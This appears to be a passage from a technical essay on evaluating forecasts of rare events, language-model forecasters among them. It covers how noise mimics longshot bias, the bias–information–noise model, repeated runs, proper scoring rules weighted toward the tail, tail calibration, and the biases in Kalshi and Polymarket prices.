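The one-parameter Prelec curve always crosses the diagonal at 1/*e*, or about 37%. Lower chances come out too high and higher ones too low. *What are we weighting for?* (Peters, Adamou and colleagues, 2020) makes a related criticism of Tversky and Kahneman's formula, that any curvature moves the crossing point away from 50%. Fitting either formula could therefore produce a tilt that isn't in the forecasts. A two-parameter Prelec curve and the straight line both avoid this.

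Swapping the axes causes a worse mistake, because it can make a longshot bias look like its opposite. Inverting a Prelec curve replaces α with 1/α, so the same bias has an α below 1 when the curve maps true chance to price and above 1 when it maps price to outcome. Moshrefi fitted the curve in the second direction, to trades from the last ten minutes of sports markets on Kalshi. Contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out, so their prices were too high, which is consistent with the usual finding in lottery experiments. Moshrefi described the result as the opposite of that finding because the exponent was above 1.

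Moshrefi's slopes also depended heavily on the fitting method. For those last ten minutes, the straight line had a slope of 1.62 in basketball, 2.05 in baseball and 4.56 in ice hockey. A second model, algebraically the same line with *a* fixed at zero, gave slopes of only 1.27 to 1.31. The actual curve was close to a step, which no straight line in log-odds fits well.

### How noise imitates bias

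Suppose an event has a true chance of 4.7%, which is −3 in log-odds, and a model's stated log-odds vary around −3 with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of its answers will lie between 1.8% and 11.9%. The upper end of that range is much further from 4.7% than the lower end, so the average answer is higher, at about 6.9%. By the same arithmetic, an event with a 95.3% chance gets an average answer of about 93.1%. The model seems to overestimate long shots and underestimate favourites, although its log-odds are right on average.

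Now suppose it answers many questions whose true log-odds also vary around −3 with a standard deviation of 1. The result depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts:

| Probability | Average stated for events with this true chance | Share of events that happen when the model states this |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

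Every row of the middle column looks like longshot bias. The slope in the last column is about 0.48, which is severe overconfidence. Chance has probably pushed a forecast of 1% down and a forecast of 20% up, so the events in both groups happen at rates closer to the average than the forecasts are. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994), Erev, Wallsten and Budescu used this effect to explain a contradiction between two lines of research. Psychologists studying how people revise their opinions had grouped judgments by objective probability and found underconfidence, while those studying calibration had grouped them by stated probability and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, then reproduced them with a model in which random error disturbs true judgments.

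The slope is easy to derive if everything is normally distributed. Write the stated log-odds as *s* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is the true log-odds, with mean *m*, and *e* is noise that has a mean of zero and is unrelated to *t*. The slope of the line that best predicts *t* from *s* is their covariance divided by the variance of *s*. Since *e* is unrelated to *t*, the covariance is just the variance of *t*, so

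slope = Var(*t*) / (Var(*t*) + Var(*e*))

In the example this is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The slope fitted to outcomes is slightly lower, at 0.48, because outcome frequencies average probabilities, not log-odds. The intercept is (1 − slope) × *m*, or −1.5, which looks like a strong tilt towards "yes" even though the model has none. The regression moves forecasts towards the batch average, not towards 50%. The same noise can therefore make a sample of long shots show "longshot bias" at a stated 20% and overconfidence at 1%.

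Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence as a regression effect seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection is fair if the question is whether a person or a model is too confident. Someone who relies on the forecasts suffers the same losses whether the errors come from noise or from an exaggeration that every run repeats, but averaging several runs can remove only the noise.

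Probability-weighting experiments also group answers by true chance, so their curves don't establish miscalibration. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) models a person as combining a noisy internal signal of a probability with prior expectations. The model reproduces the familiar curve, including in data from 86 people who judged what percentage of dots were one colour. Yet if the prior expectations match how often each probability occurs in the questions, the model's estimates are perfectly calibrated when grouped by estimate. Peters and colleagues likewise argue that giving rare events extra weight can be a sensible response to sparse data. An event that happens 0.1% of the time will usually occur zero times or once in 100 observations, so its observed frequency will usually be either zero or ten times the true rate.

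Evaluators of real forecasts don't know the true chances, so they normally group forecasts by stated probability. They come close to grouping by true chance when they sort questions by market price and average the model's answers at each price. In that comparison, a noisy model will appear to hedge.

### What the Murphy decomposition can identify

Noise both raises REL and lowers RES. In the example, it raises REL from zero to 0.0058 and cuts RES from 0.0047 to 0.0021. UNC stays at 0.0645, so the Brier score rises from 0.0598 to 0.0683, which is worse than always stating the base rate. Recalibration would remove the 0.0058 of REL but could not restore the lost RES.

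By contrast, a consistent distortion, such as doubling all of a model's log-odds, raises REL but leaves RES unchanged, because the forecasts still sort the questions into the same groups.

A forecaster with no random variation can produce the same high REL and low RES as a noisy model if it sees only part of the evidence and exaggerates what it sees. If its evidence is just good enough to match the noisy model's recalibrated forecasts, and its exaggeration turns each of those into the noisy model's stated forecast, then forecasts and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both cases. REL, RES, AUC and the fitted slope are all calculated from that distribution, so they are identical for the two forecasters. Distinguishing them requires either more data, such as repeated runs, or more assumptions.

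### The bias–information–noise model

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, take mainly the second route. They built their BIN model for human forecasting tournaments, where they used it to estimate that most of the benefit of training in probability came from reduced noise. Their introductory example is a forecaster predicting whether two fair coins will both land heads. Someone who has seen the first coin says 50% if it was heads and 0% otherwise, so the forecasts vary only because of real information. Someone who has seen the first coin and mistaken an irrelevant third coin for the second says 100% if both coins they saw were heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still correct at 25%, but the variance is now 0.1875, of which only 0.0625 is related to the outcome and the other 0.125 is noise.

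The full model imagines a hidden total of all the evidence for and against an event, *Z\**. It is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the event happens if *Z\** is above zero. Its mean, μ\*, is set to match the base rate. The forecaster's own reading of the evidence is another normal variable, *Z*, and three quantities describe how it relates to *Z\**:

- Bias (μ) is the mean of *Z* minus the mean of *Z\**.
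- Information (γ) is the covariance of *Z* and *Z\**, from 0 for none to 1 for omniscience.
- Noise (δ) is the variance of *Z* minus that covariance.

The forecaster then states the probability Φ(*Z*/√(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a value on the normal scale into a probability. This formula contains the model's most important assumption, that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both. Satopää and colleagues show that the corrected forecasts would look just like those of an unbiased, noiseless forecaster with less information, γ²/(γ + δ) instead of γ, so nobody could identify the components from the forecasts.

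The model also assumes that the forecasters in a group are interchangeable and that events are independent and have the same base rate. "Yes" needs a consistent meaning across questions, so Satopää and colleagues recoded them to make "yes" always mean a change from the status quo.

In this model, forecasts for long shots can be too high on average even when bias is zero. The average stated probability is Φ((μ\* + μ)/√(1 + δ)). With a base rate of 5%, no bias and a δ of 1, which is close to the estimate for untrained people in the tournament, that average is 12%. An evaluator who saw only the base rate and the average forecast would think the forecasters were biased towards "yes".

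Hedging is a greater difficulty. Satopää and colleagues deliberately count both overconfidence and underconfidence as noise. A forecaster who consistently exaggerates gets a positive δ, even if every run gives the same answer. But a forecaster who consistently hedges has too little variance in *Z*, so δ would have to be negative, which the model doesn't allow. Longshot bias would take the form of hedging, so the slope-and-shift test is still needed to look for it.

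In simulations, the model recovered the true values reasonably well, but the main example had a 21% base rate and 75 forecasters in each group. A test with a 2% base rate and five runs per question provides far less information.

### Measuring noise with repeated runs

Language models have one great advantage over people here, which is that an evaluator can ask them the same question again without their remembering the first answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance of a model's scores into variance between questions and variance between runs on the same question. The same split works for stated log-odds:

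1. Run each question *K* times in separate conversations and convert the answers to log-odds.
2. Calculate the variance among the runs for each question and average it over the questions. This is the run noise, *V*.
3. Calculate the variance of the questions' average log-odds and subtract *V*/*K*. This is the variance between questions, *B*.
4. Calculate *B*/(*B* + *V*). If run noise were the only fault, the fitted slope would be close to this figure.

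With *B* = 1 and *V* = 0.25, the figure is 0.8. Run noise alone would explain a fitted slope of 0.8, but a slope of 0.5 means that something else is also making the forecasts too extreme. The cause may be consistent exaggeration or an error that every run repeats, such as misreading the question or trusting the same bad article. Repeated errors like these add to *B*, although they are as useless for forecasting as run noise. Repeated runs therefore measure only part of a model's noise.

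The size of that part varies. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses. The forecasts were therefore stable across repeats, but they could still be inaccurate.

Run noise was much larger in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). Averaging ten runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and Perplexity improved the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the run variance, so the full variance must have been about 0.011, a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points. Averaging also reduced the mean squared error between forecasts for an event and for its negation by 76%, which by the same arithmetic implies that about 85% of that inconsistency was run noise. For sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%, the error fell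 by only 21%, so most of that error was common to the runs.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on each of 965 news questions. Taking the median of the five runs improved the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 and AUC from 0.725 to 0.742, but the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell only from 0.110 to 0.107. Noise between runs therefore reduced the model's discrimination somewhat, but most of its miscalibration had another source.

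A more direct test is to average the log-odds from increasing numbers of runs and refit the slope each time. If the true log-odds and the run noise both have a variance of 1, the slope should rise from 0.5 with one run to 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten. A slope that doesn't change suggests a cause that all the runs share.

Averaging runs can also raise the slope above 1. Suppose a model states half the true log-odds, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on questions whose true log-odds average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance between true and stated log-odds is 0.5 and the variance of the stated log-odds is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the slope is 1. Each run looks calibrated because the hedging offsets the noise. Averaging many runs removes the noise but not the hedging, so the slope rises to 2. A model can therefore pass the test on single runs but show strong longshot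 bias when its runs are averaged.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that noise made scores based on one forecast per question vary considerably, even when averaged over 1,610 questions. It warned that error bars greatly understate the uncertainty if they account only for the choice of questions.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Long shots too high and favourites too low, with *b* above 1 | Hedging | *b* stays above 1 when runs are averaged in log-odds, and answers about an event and its complement add up to about 100% |
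| Long shots and favourites both too high, with *a* below 0 and *b* near 1 | Tilt towards "yes" | Separate answers about an event and its complement add up to more than 100% |
| *b* below 1 in single runs but close to 1 after averaging | Run-to-run noise | *b* rises at the rate that the measured run variance predicts |
| *b* below 1 however many runs are averaged | Consistent exaggeration, or an error that every run repeats | New wording or different search results change the answers if the cause is a repeated error |
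| *b* near 1 in single runs but above 1 after averaging | Hedging that offsets run noise | Run variance is large, and recalibrating the averaged forecasts improves their score on new questions |
| Long shots too high when grouped by true chance or market price, but not when grouped by stated probability | Noise, or cautious estimates from weak evidence | The gap shrinks when runs are averaged in log-odds if the cause is run noise |
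| Long shots too high, but the sample has no favourites | Hedging, tilt or noise | Add questions where "yes" is very likely, then refit *a* and *b* |
| Low RES and low REL | Little usable information | Another forecaster gets a higher RES on the same questions if the model missed available evidence |

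## Scores that give weight to the tail

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a model gives it 1%. On average, this tenfold error worsens the model's Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. Giving 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens it by the same amount. The log score worsens on average by 0.0067 for the first error and 0.0141 for the second.

The tiny Brier penalty matters most when a test mixes long shots with other questions. If a model states 1% for 900 events that each have a true chance of 0.1%, the expected penalties add up to 0.073. Stating 77% on a single question whose true chance is 50% gives the same expected penalty. Under the log score, the total expected penalty for the 900 tenfold errors is about 35 times the penalty for that single error.

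### What the log score costs

If a forecaster gives a 0% chance to an event that happens, their average log score becomes infinitely bad and stays that way. Even without zeros, a few bad misses can determine how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. One ranked third on the Brier score but last on the log score, because some very confident forecasts were wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, though ten forecasters are too few to estimate it precisely.

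The floors that prevent infinite scores also hide some of the worst errors. Turtel and colleagues, who used several scores as training rewards, limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, and they acknowledge that this weakens the penalty for overconfidence at the low end. If a model states 0.001% for events that happen 1% of the time, its expected log penalty is 0.059. A floor of 0.1% cuts that to 0.014, the same as for a model that stated 0.1%, so the score can't distinguish probabilities that are a thousand times too low from ones that are ten times too low.

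### Scores as weights on decisions

The two scores differ because they weight decisions differently. The $3,000 precaution against a $100,000 loss is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 3%. Someone who relies on a forecast can make two mistakes. Buying the precaution when the event doesn't happen wastes $3,000, and failing to buy it when the event does happen costs $97,000 more than perfect foresight would have. If the loss is counted as 1 and the threshold is θ, these costs are θ and 1 − θ.

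Every proper score for yes/no events is a weighted total of these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces this result back to 1966. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, *w*(θ) = 2. The log score uses *w*(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 201 at 0.5%.

If the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, only people whose thresholds lie between *p* and *q* make the wrong decision. On average, the mistake costs each of them the distance from θ to *p*, so the expected penalty is

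∫ (θ − *p*) *w*(θ) dθ, taken from *p* to *q*

With *w* = 2, this gives (*q* − *p*)², the Brier penalty. The penalty for confusing 0.1% with 1% is tiny because only 0.9% of thresholds lie between them.

An evaluator can therefore design a proper score by choosing the weights. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, proposed a family with two adjustable parameters, α and β:

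*w*(θ) = θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Setting both parameters to 1 gives half the Brier score. Setting both to 0 and dropping the constant gives the log score. When both parameters are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), which is 20% for Beta(2,8) and 3% for Beta(3,97).

| Share of weight on thresholds | Brier | Beta(2,8) | Beta(3,97) |
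|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 1–10% | 9% | 22% | 92% |
| 10–40% | 30% | 70% | 0.2% |
| Above 40% | 60% | 7% | 0% |

Beta(2,8), which Turtel and colleagues describe as giving more weight to errors at low probabilities, gives more weight than the Brier score between about 1.5% and 37%. Below 1.5% it gives less, because its weight falls to zero as the threshold approaches zero. When the true probability is 0.1%, stating 1% instead adds about half as much expected penalty under Beta(2,8) as under a Brier score scaled to the same total weight. Beta(2,8) therefore suits decisions with thresholds around 10% or 20%, but is a poor choice for testing whether a model can distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

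Beta(3,97) suits the precaution much better. But Merkle and Steyvers point out that as α and β grow in proportion, the weight narrows around the chosen threshold and the score becomes almost flat elsewhere. Under Beta(30,90), which centres on 25%, a forecaster who always says 85% gets practically the same score as one who always says 50%.

### Comparing two forecasters at every threshold

When forecasts have many users, nobody may know which thresholds matter. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, in a chart called a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the decision. For a finite set of forecasts, checking the curves on either side of each stated probability shows whether they cross.

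Consider again Model C, which gave 20% to 1,000 events that happened 11% of the time and 5% to 9,000 that happened 1% of the time. Model D gave 2% to all of them. If each event would cause a $100,000 loss, the average cost per question, compared with perfect foresight, is as follows:

| Decision threshold | Model C | Model C recalibrated | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2,940 | $1,140 | $1,940 |
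| 8% | $1,540 | $1,540 | $1,840 |
| 15% | $2,100 | $1,700 | $1,700 |

Model D has the better Brier score, but Model C is more useful to anyone with a threshold between 5% and 11%. Model D is more useful between 2% and 5% and between 11% and 20%. Outside these ranges, both models lead to the same decisions. Once recalibrated, Model C is at least as useful as Model D at every threshold, so no proper score could rank it lower.

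One forecaster seldom beats another at every threshold. When Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for artificial data resembling Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters, this happened in only three of the 45 pairs. One forecaster did best over a wide range of thresholds, but another did best between 2% and 4%.

The curves also need error bars. In another of their examples, a survey of economists predicted US recessions better than an interest-rate model at every threshold over 186 quarters, but the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds.

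### Why scoring only the disasters fails

If people examine long-shot forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) introduce this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters face no penalty for exaggerating when no disaster occurs, because nobody checks their forecasts.

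Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes whose variance was only one-third predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it honestly. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5 standard deviations. Over all the outcomes, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against the honest forecaster's 2.12. When the outcomes were highly predictable, the honest forecaster did better even on the extreme cases, so scoring only extreme outcomes is most likely to mislead when outcomes are hard to predict.

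The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation and economic growth. Scoring only the extreme quarters made the best model look poor, and it made all four seem to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

Giving extra weight to events that happened is a milder form of the same mistake. If each of them counts *k* times, a forecaster who believes the chance is *p* gets the best expected score by stating

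*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If a score gives tenfold weight to cases where the event happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 9%, and one who believes it is 5% by reporting 34%. This holds for any proper score weighted this way, so switching from Brier to log doesn't remove the distortion.

The remedy is to keep every case and use weights that don't depend on the outcome. Forecasts of a quantity such as inflation often come as a full probability distribution, which is usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every level the quantity might exceed. A threshold-weighted version counts only the high levels, or gives them more weight. Quiet quarters stay in the sample, so false alarms still worsen the score. In the simulation, the honest forecaster again did far better on this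 score, with 0.018 against 0.575 (lower is better).

For yes/no events, an evaluator can weight the decision thresholds, as the beta family does, or select questions using information known in advance, such as a market price.

But a weighted score can't make up for a lack of events. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores identified the better of two forecasts, the weighted scores had no consistent advantage over the ordinary ones. At very high thresholds they could even favour the worse forecast, because if no outcome reaches the threshold, the forecast that gave the least probability to reaching it automatically gets the best score.

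When events are rare, the wrong model can get the better score by chance, whichever score is used. Switching scores mostly makes one kind of mistake less likely and the other more likely. Suppose one model gives 1% to each of 500 independent events and another gives 0.1%. If 1% is right, the 0.1% model still gets the better Brier score whenever two or fewer events happen, which has a 12% chance. It gets the better log score only when one or none happens, which has a 4% chance. But if 0.1% is right, the 1% model gets the better log score 9% of the time and the better Brier score only about 1% of the time.

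### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution of a quantity from a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour, because such a forecast can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible one. Giving more weight to the tail in the score doesn't solve this problem.

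Allen and colleagues therefore check calibration in the tail directly, in two parts. For rainfall above 50 mm, the parts are:

- **Occurrence:** does rainfall exceed 50 mm as often as the forecasts imply? The test divides the observed frequency by the average forecast probability, and the ratio should approach 1 as the level rises.
- **Severity:** when rainfall does exceed 50 mm, is the excess distributed as forecast?

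A forecast needs to get both the frequency and the size of the excesses right. If it makes every extreme level five times too likely to be exceeded, it can still describe the size of the excesses perfectly. It can also get the overall frequency right but assign the dangerous conditions to the wrong days, so that it underestimates the excesses when they occur.

The occurrence test also works for yes/no questions. It divides the number of long shots that happened by the expected number, which is the sum of their stated probabilities. If a model gives 0.1% to each of 10,000 events and 50 happen, the ratio is 5, an obvious failure, yet REL is only 0.000016. Repeating the calculation for forecasts below 10%, below 1% and below 0.1% shows whether the relative error grows as the stated probabilities approach zero. The lowest group will often be too small to support a conclusion. If the expected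 number of events is one, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, even if the forecasts are calibrated.

The severity test doesn't apply to a single yes/no question, such as whether a coup will happen, because the outcome has no excess over a threshold to measure. A partial version is possible when several questions concern the same quantity. If a model gives a 4% probability to inflation above 5% and a 1% probability to inflation above 8%, this implies that inflation will exceed 8% in a quarter of the cases where it exceeds 5%. An evaluator can check that fraction with enough separate countries or years.

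### Probabilities near one in a million

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) designed a score for far smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It evaluates estimates of how often a language model produces a particular token (a word or part of one) when given random inputs, rather than forecasts of world events. Ordinary sampling is too slow for events this rare, so researchers use estimation methods, some of which often return exactly zero. An earlier score for this task, the Itakura–Saito loss, is infinite for those zeros.

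Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is the threshold integral from earlier with the weight

*w*(θ) = (θ + ε)^(−α)

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α, which is separate from the α of the beta family, sets the balance between estimates that are too high and too low. With a negligible ε and a small true probability, the balance works out like this:

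| α | Equivalent score for small probabilities | Cost of a tenfold overestimate relative to a tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 100 |
| 1 | Log | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | None in common use | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 0.21 |

Even the log score penalizes a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate, as the comparison of floors showed. An evaluator who fears missed disasters more than false alarms needs an α above 1.5. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing product safety and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

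The choice of α changed the result of their comparison. On three small language models, their new estimation method did about as well as its main rival or better when α was 1.5. The rival, which tended to overestimate, did better when α was 2.

Parulekar and Liu also multiply each penalty by a power of the true probability, so that a tenfold error receives about the same penalty at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. They could do this because earlier researchers had measured the true frequencies on about 4.3 billion random inputs. But the rarest tokens appeared only about four times, so their measured frequencies have a standard error of nearly 50%.

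Nobody knows the true chance of a coup or default. The unscaled loss is still a proper score for yes/no outcomes, but it is very volatile. With α at 1.5 and ε at 0.01%, a forecast of 0.1% receives a penalty of about 56 if the event happens and 0.03 if it doesn't, so a few events can determine the whole comparison. An evaluator could scale the penalties by a historical frequency or market price fixed in advance. Scaling by the outcome or by the model's own forecast would remove the incentive to forecast honestly.

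### Choosing a score

Because rankings can depend on the score, the evaluator should choose it before seeing any results, starting from the decision the forecasts will inform.

| Use of the forecasts | Suitable score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One decision with a known threshold | Average cost at that threshold | Errors that don't cross the threshold have no effect |
| One decision with a roughly known threshold | A beta score centred there, such as Beta(3,97) for 3% | Forecasts far from the threshold get nearly equal scores |
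| Many decisions with different thresholds | Murphy diagram | There is often no overall winner |
| Pricing insurance or bets, where a factor of ten matters | Log score | Zeros, or the floor that replaces them, can decide the result |
| Predicting how many events in a large batch will happen | Actual events divided by expected events | It doesn't measure discrimination |
| Forecasting the size of extremes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, with a check of tail calibration | It needs outcomes in the tail |
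| Estimating tiny probabilities that heavy sampling can verify | Shifted-Power Bregman loss | The ranking can depend on α |
| General forecasting, where errors of several percentage points matter most | Brier score | Tenfold errors below 1% barely change it |

The log score with a very low floor is a reasonable main measure for a general test of long shots. A Murphy diagram with thresholds from about 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic axis would show which decisions account for any difference between two models.

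## Using market prices as a yardstick

Researchers often compare a model's forecasts with prediction-market prices because prices are available immediately, while outcomes may take months. On Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 5 cents as a 5% chance. But if long shots are overpriced, the price overstates their chances, which is the same bias the test is meant to find in the model.

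### How far off the prices are

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 contracts traded on Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025. They recorded final prices and, where possible, prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both sides of each trade gave 313,972 prices. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average after fees, while those above 50 cents made small gains. This pattern appeared at every level of trading volume, though it was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

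Those losses correspond to much smaller errors in probability. If a contract costs *p* and wins with probability *r*, its average return before fees is *r*/*p* − 1. In an example from Bürgi and colleagues, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40%, while a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains only 3.1%. A straight line fitted to their data gives a winning rate of about 3.4% for 5-cent contracts.

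The same effect is larger on Polymarket. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents paid 1.17 cents on average and got back about 0.94 cents. The prices were off by only 0.23 percentage points, but the buyers lost 19.35% of their money. At a price of 50 cents, the same error would have cost them less than half a percent.

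Even the direction of the result depends on how the contracts are averaged:

| What counts equally | Average return on long shots | 95% interval | Winning rate minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to 8.30% | −0.23 points |
| Each contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.24 points |
| Each event | +4.09% | 1.29% to 6.90% | +0.20 points |

In the middle row, long shots won more often than their prices implied and still lost money. This can happen because the same error is larger relative to the price of a cheaper contract. Suppose a 1-cent contract wins 0.5% of the time and a 9-cent contract wins 10% of the time. The average error is +0.25 points, but the returns are −50% and +11%, which average −19%. The last row is positive because events with many contracts, such as elections with many candidates, tended to have worse returns, and this calculation gives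 them less weight.

The largest errors were in the middle of the price range. When each contract counted equally, prices just above 35 cents were 5.9 points too high and prices just above 60 cents were 7.3 points too low. In the tail, below 10 cents, the error never exceeded 0.53 points and changed sign from one price to the next.

### Where the direction reverses

Polymarket's long shots were not overpriced in every category:

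| Category | Return with contracts weighted equally | Return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

Both sports figures are compatible with zero, but they give no sign of the usual bias.

In weather markets, the bias changes as the outcome approaches. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities over 2,189 city-days. Long shots were about 0.9 points too expensive 48 hours before the day's temperature peak, and slightly too cheap three to nine hours before it. Favourites priced between 75 and 95 cents were about ten points too expensive six hours before the peak, the opposite of the favourite–longshot bias. Betting against long shots 30 to 48 hours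 ahead won 97.8% of the time in the July test data but lost 0.13% of the money staked, before fees.

Moshrefi analyzed 23 million trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games and found that prices were close to calibrated from about four hours to half an hour before the market closed. In the last ten minutes, contracts at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Some of that gap between price and win rate may come from counting back from the end of the game, which traders couldn't know in advance. If a losing hockey team equalizes, the game goes to overtime, and trades made just before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The trades that remain come disproportionately from games in which the comeback failed. The temperature study could have a similar problem, because nobody knows when a day's peak will come until it has passed.

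Moshrefi also found overpricing in parlays, which pay only if several bets all win. A parlay of two unrelated 20-cent contracts should cost 4 cents (0.20 × 0.20). Kalshi's parlays cost more than this calculation implied, and the markup grew with the number of bets, even when the individual prices were well calibrated. An evaluator who tests a model's long-shot probabilities against parlay prices would therefore be comparing them with numbers that are too high.

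### Why a price is not a probability

The way an exchange works can make prices differ from probabilities even if traders make no mistakes. Kalshi's prices in the study were whole cents from 1 to 99, so a contract on an event with a 0.2% chance couldn't trade below 1 cent, five times its fair value. Buyers and sellers also face different prices. If people are offering to buy a contract at 1 cent and sell it at 3 cents, the last trade could have been at either price.

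Small pricing errors can persist when fees exceed the profit from correcting them. During the period of the Kalshi study, a trader who accepted someone else's offer paid a fee of 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) dollars per contract, or about a third of a cent whether betting on an event at 5 cents or against it at 95 cents. If the event's true chance was 4.8%, betting against it would have gained 0.2 cents on average before the fee and lost money after it. But fees can't fully explain the mispricing, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on long shots in Polymarket's fee-free markets too.

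A long shot that settles far in the future can stay overpriced because betting against it ties up money. Someone who pays 95 cents to bet against a 3% event gets back 97 cents on average, a gain of 2.1%. That is attractive if the contract settles next week but not if it settles in two years. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier work by Page and Clemen on the exchange InTrade, where long shots were overpriced well before closing but not near it.

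*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* reports a similar pattern on Kalshi, using the slope from the log-odds regression described earlier. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. The average slope was 0.99 in the final hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. It was 1.83 for political contracts between two days and a month from settlement, and 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour. If there is no general tilt towards "yes" or "no", a 10-cent price would mean a 1.8% chance for those political contracts and an 18% chance for the weather contracts. These slopes come from prices between 5 and 95 cents, so they may not hold for rarer events. Estimation noise also accounts for about half of the variation between them.

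A market price doesn't necessarily equal traders' average belief. In a model by the economist Charles Manski, traders stake all their money on whichever side they prefer, and a price *p* is compatible with an average belief anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². At 5 cents, the range is 0.25% to 9.75%. Under other assumptions about how much people bet, the price equals the average belief, but that belief can still be wrong.

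Bürgi and colleagues concluded that both disagreement and misperception affected prices on Kalshi. Traders who posted offers and waited lost 9.6% on the average contract, while those who accepted offers lost 31.5%. In a model with disagreement but no misperception, the traders who posted offers would have made a profit, with the highest returns on cheap contracts. The model matched the data only when the average belief was moved about 9% of the way from the truth towards 50%, which turns a true 3% into about 7%.

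### Mistaking the market's errors for the model's

Suppose 1,000 events have a market price of 5 cents and 30 of them happen. One model gives each event 3%, another gives 4% and a third gives 5%. The first model is calibrated, and the other two overestimate long shots. An evaluator who used the market price as the yardstick would wrongly conclude that the third model is calibrated and that the other two give probabilities that are too low.

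An unbiased price can also mislead if it is noisy. Take the noisy model from earlier, whose 1% forecasts came true 2.8% of the time, and suppose that the market is just as noisy but makes independent errors. For events that the market prices at 1%, the model's typical forecast will be 2.2%, which looks like longshot bias. The market's typical price will also be 2.2% for events that the model puts at 1%. Each appears to overestimate long shots when the evaluator sorts by the other's forecasts, although both are overconfident at 1%.

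### Models that have seen the price

A model that copies the market's price inherits the market's skill at telling long shots apart, along with its biases. Copying is a risk on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, because half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the standard prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due.

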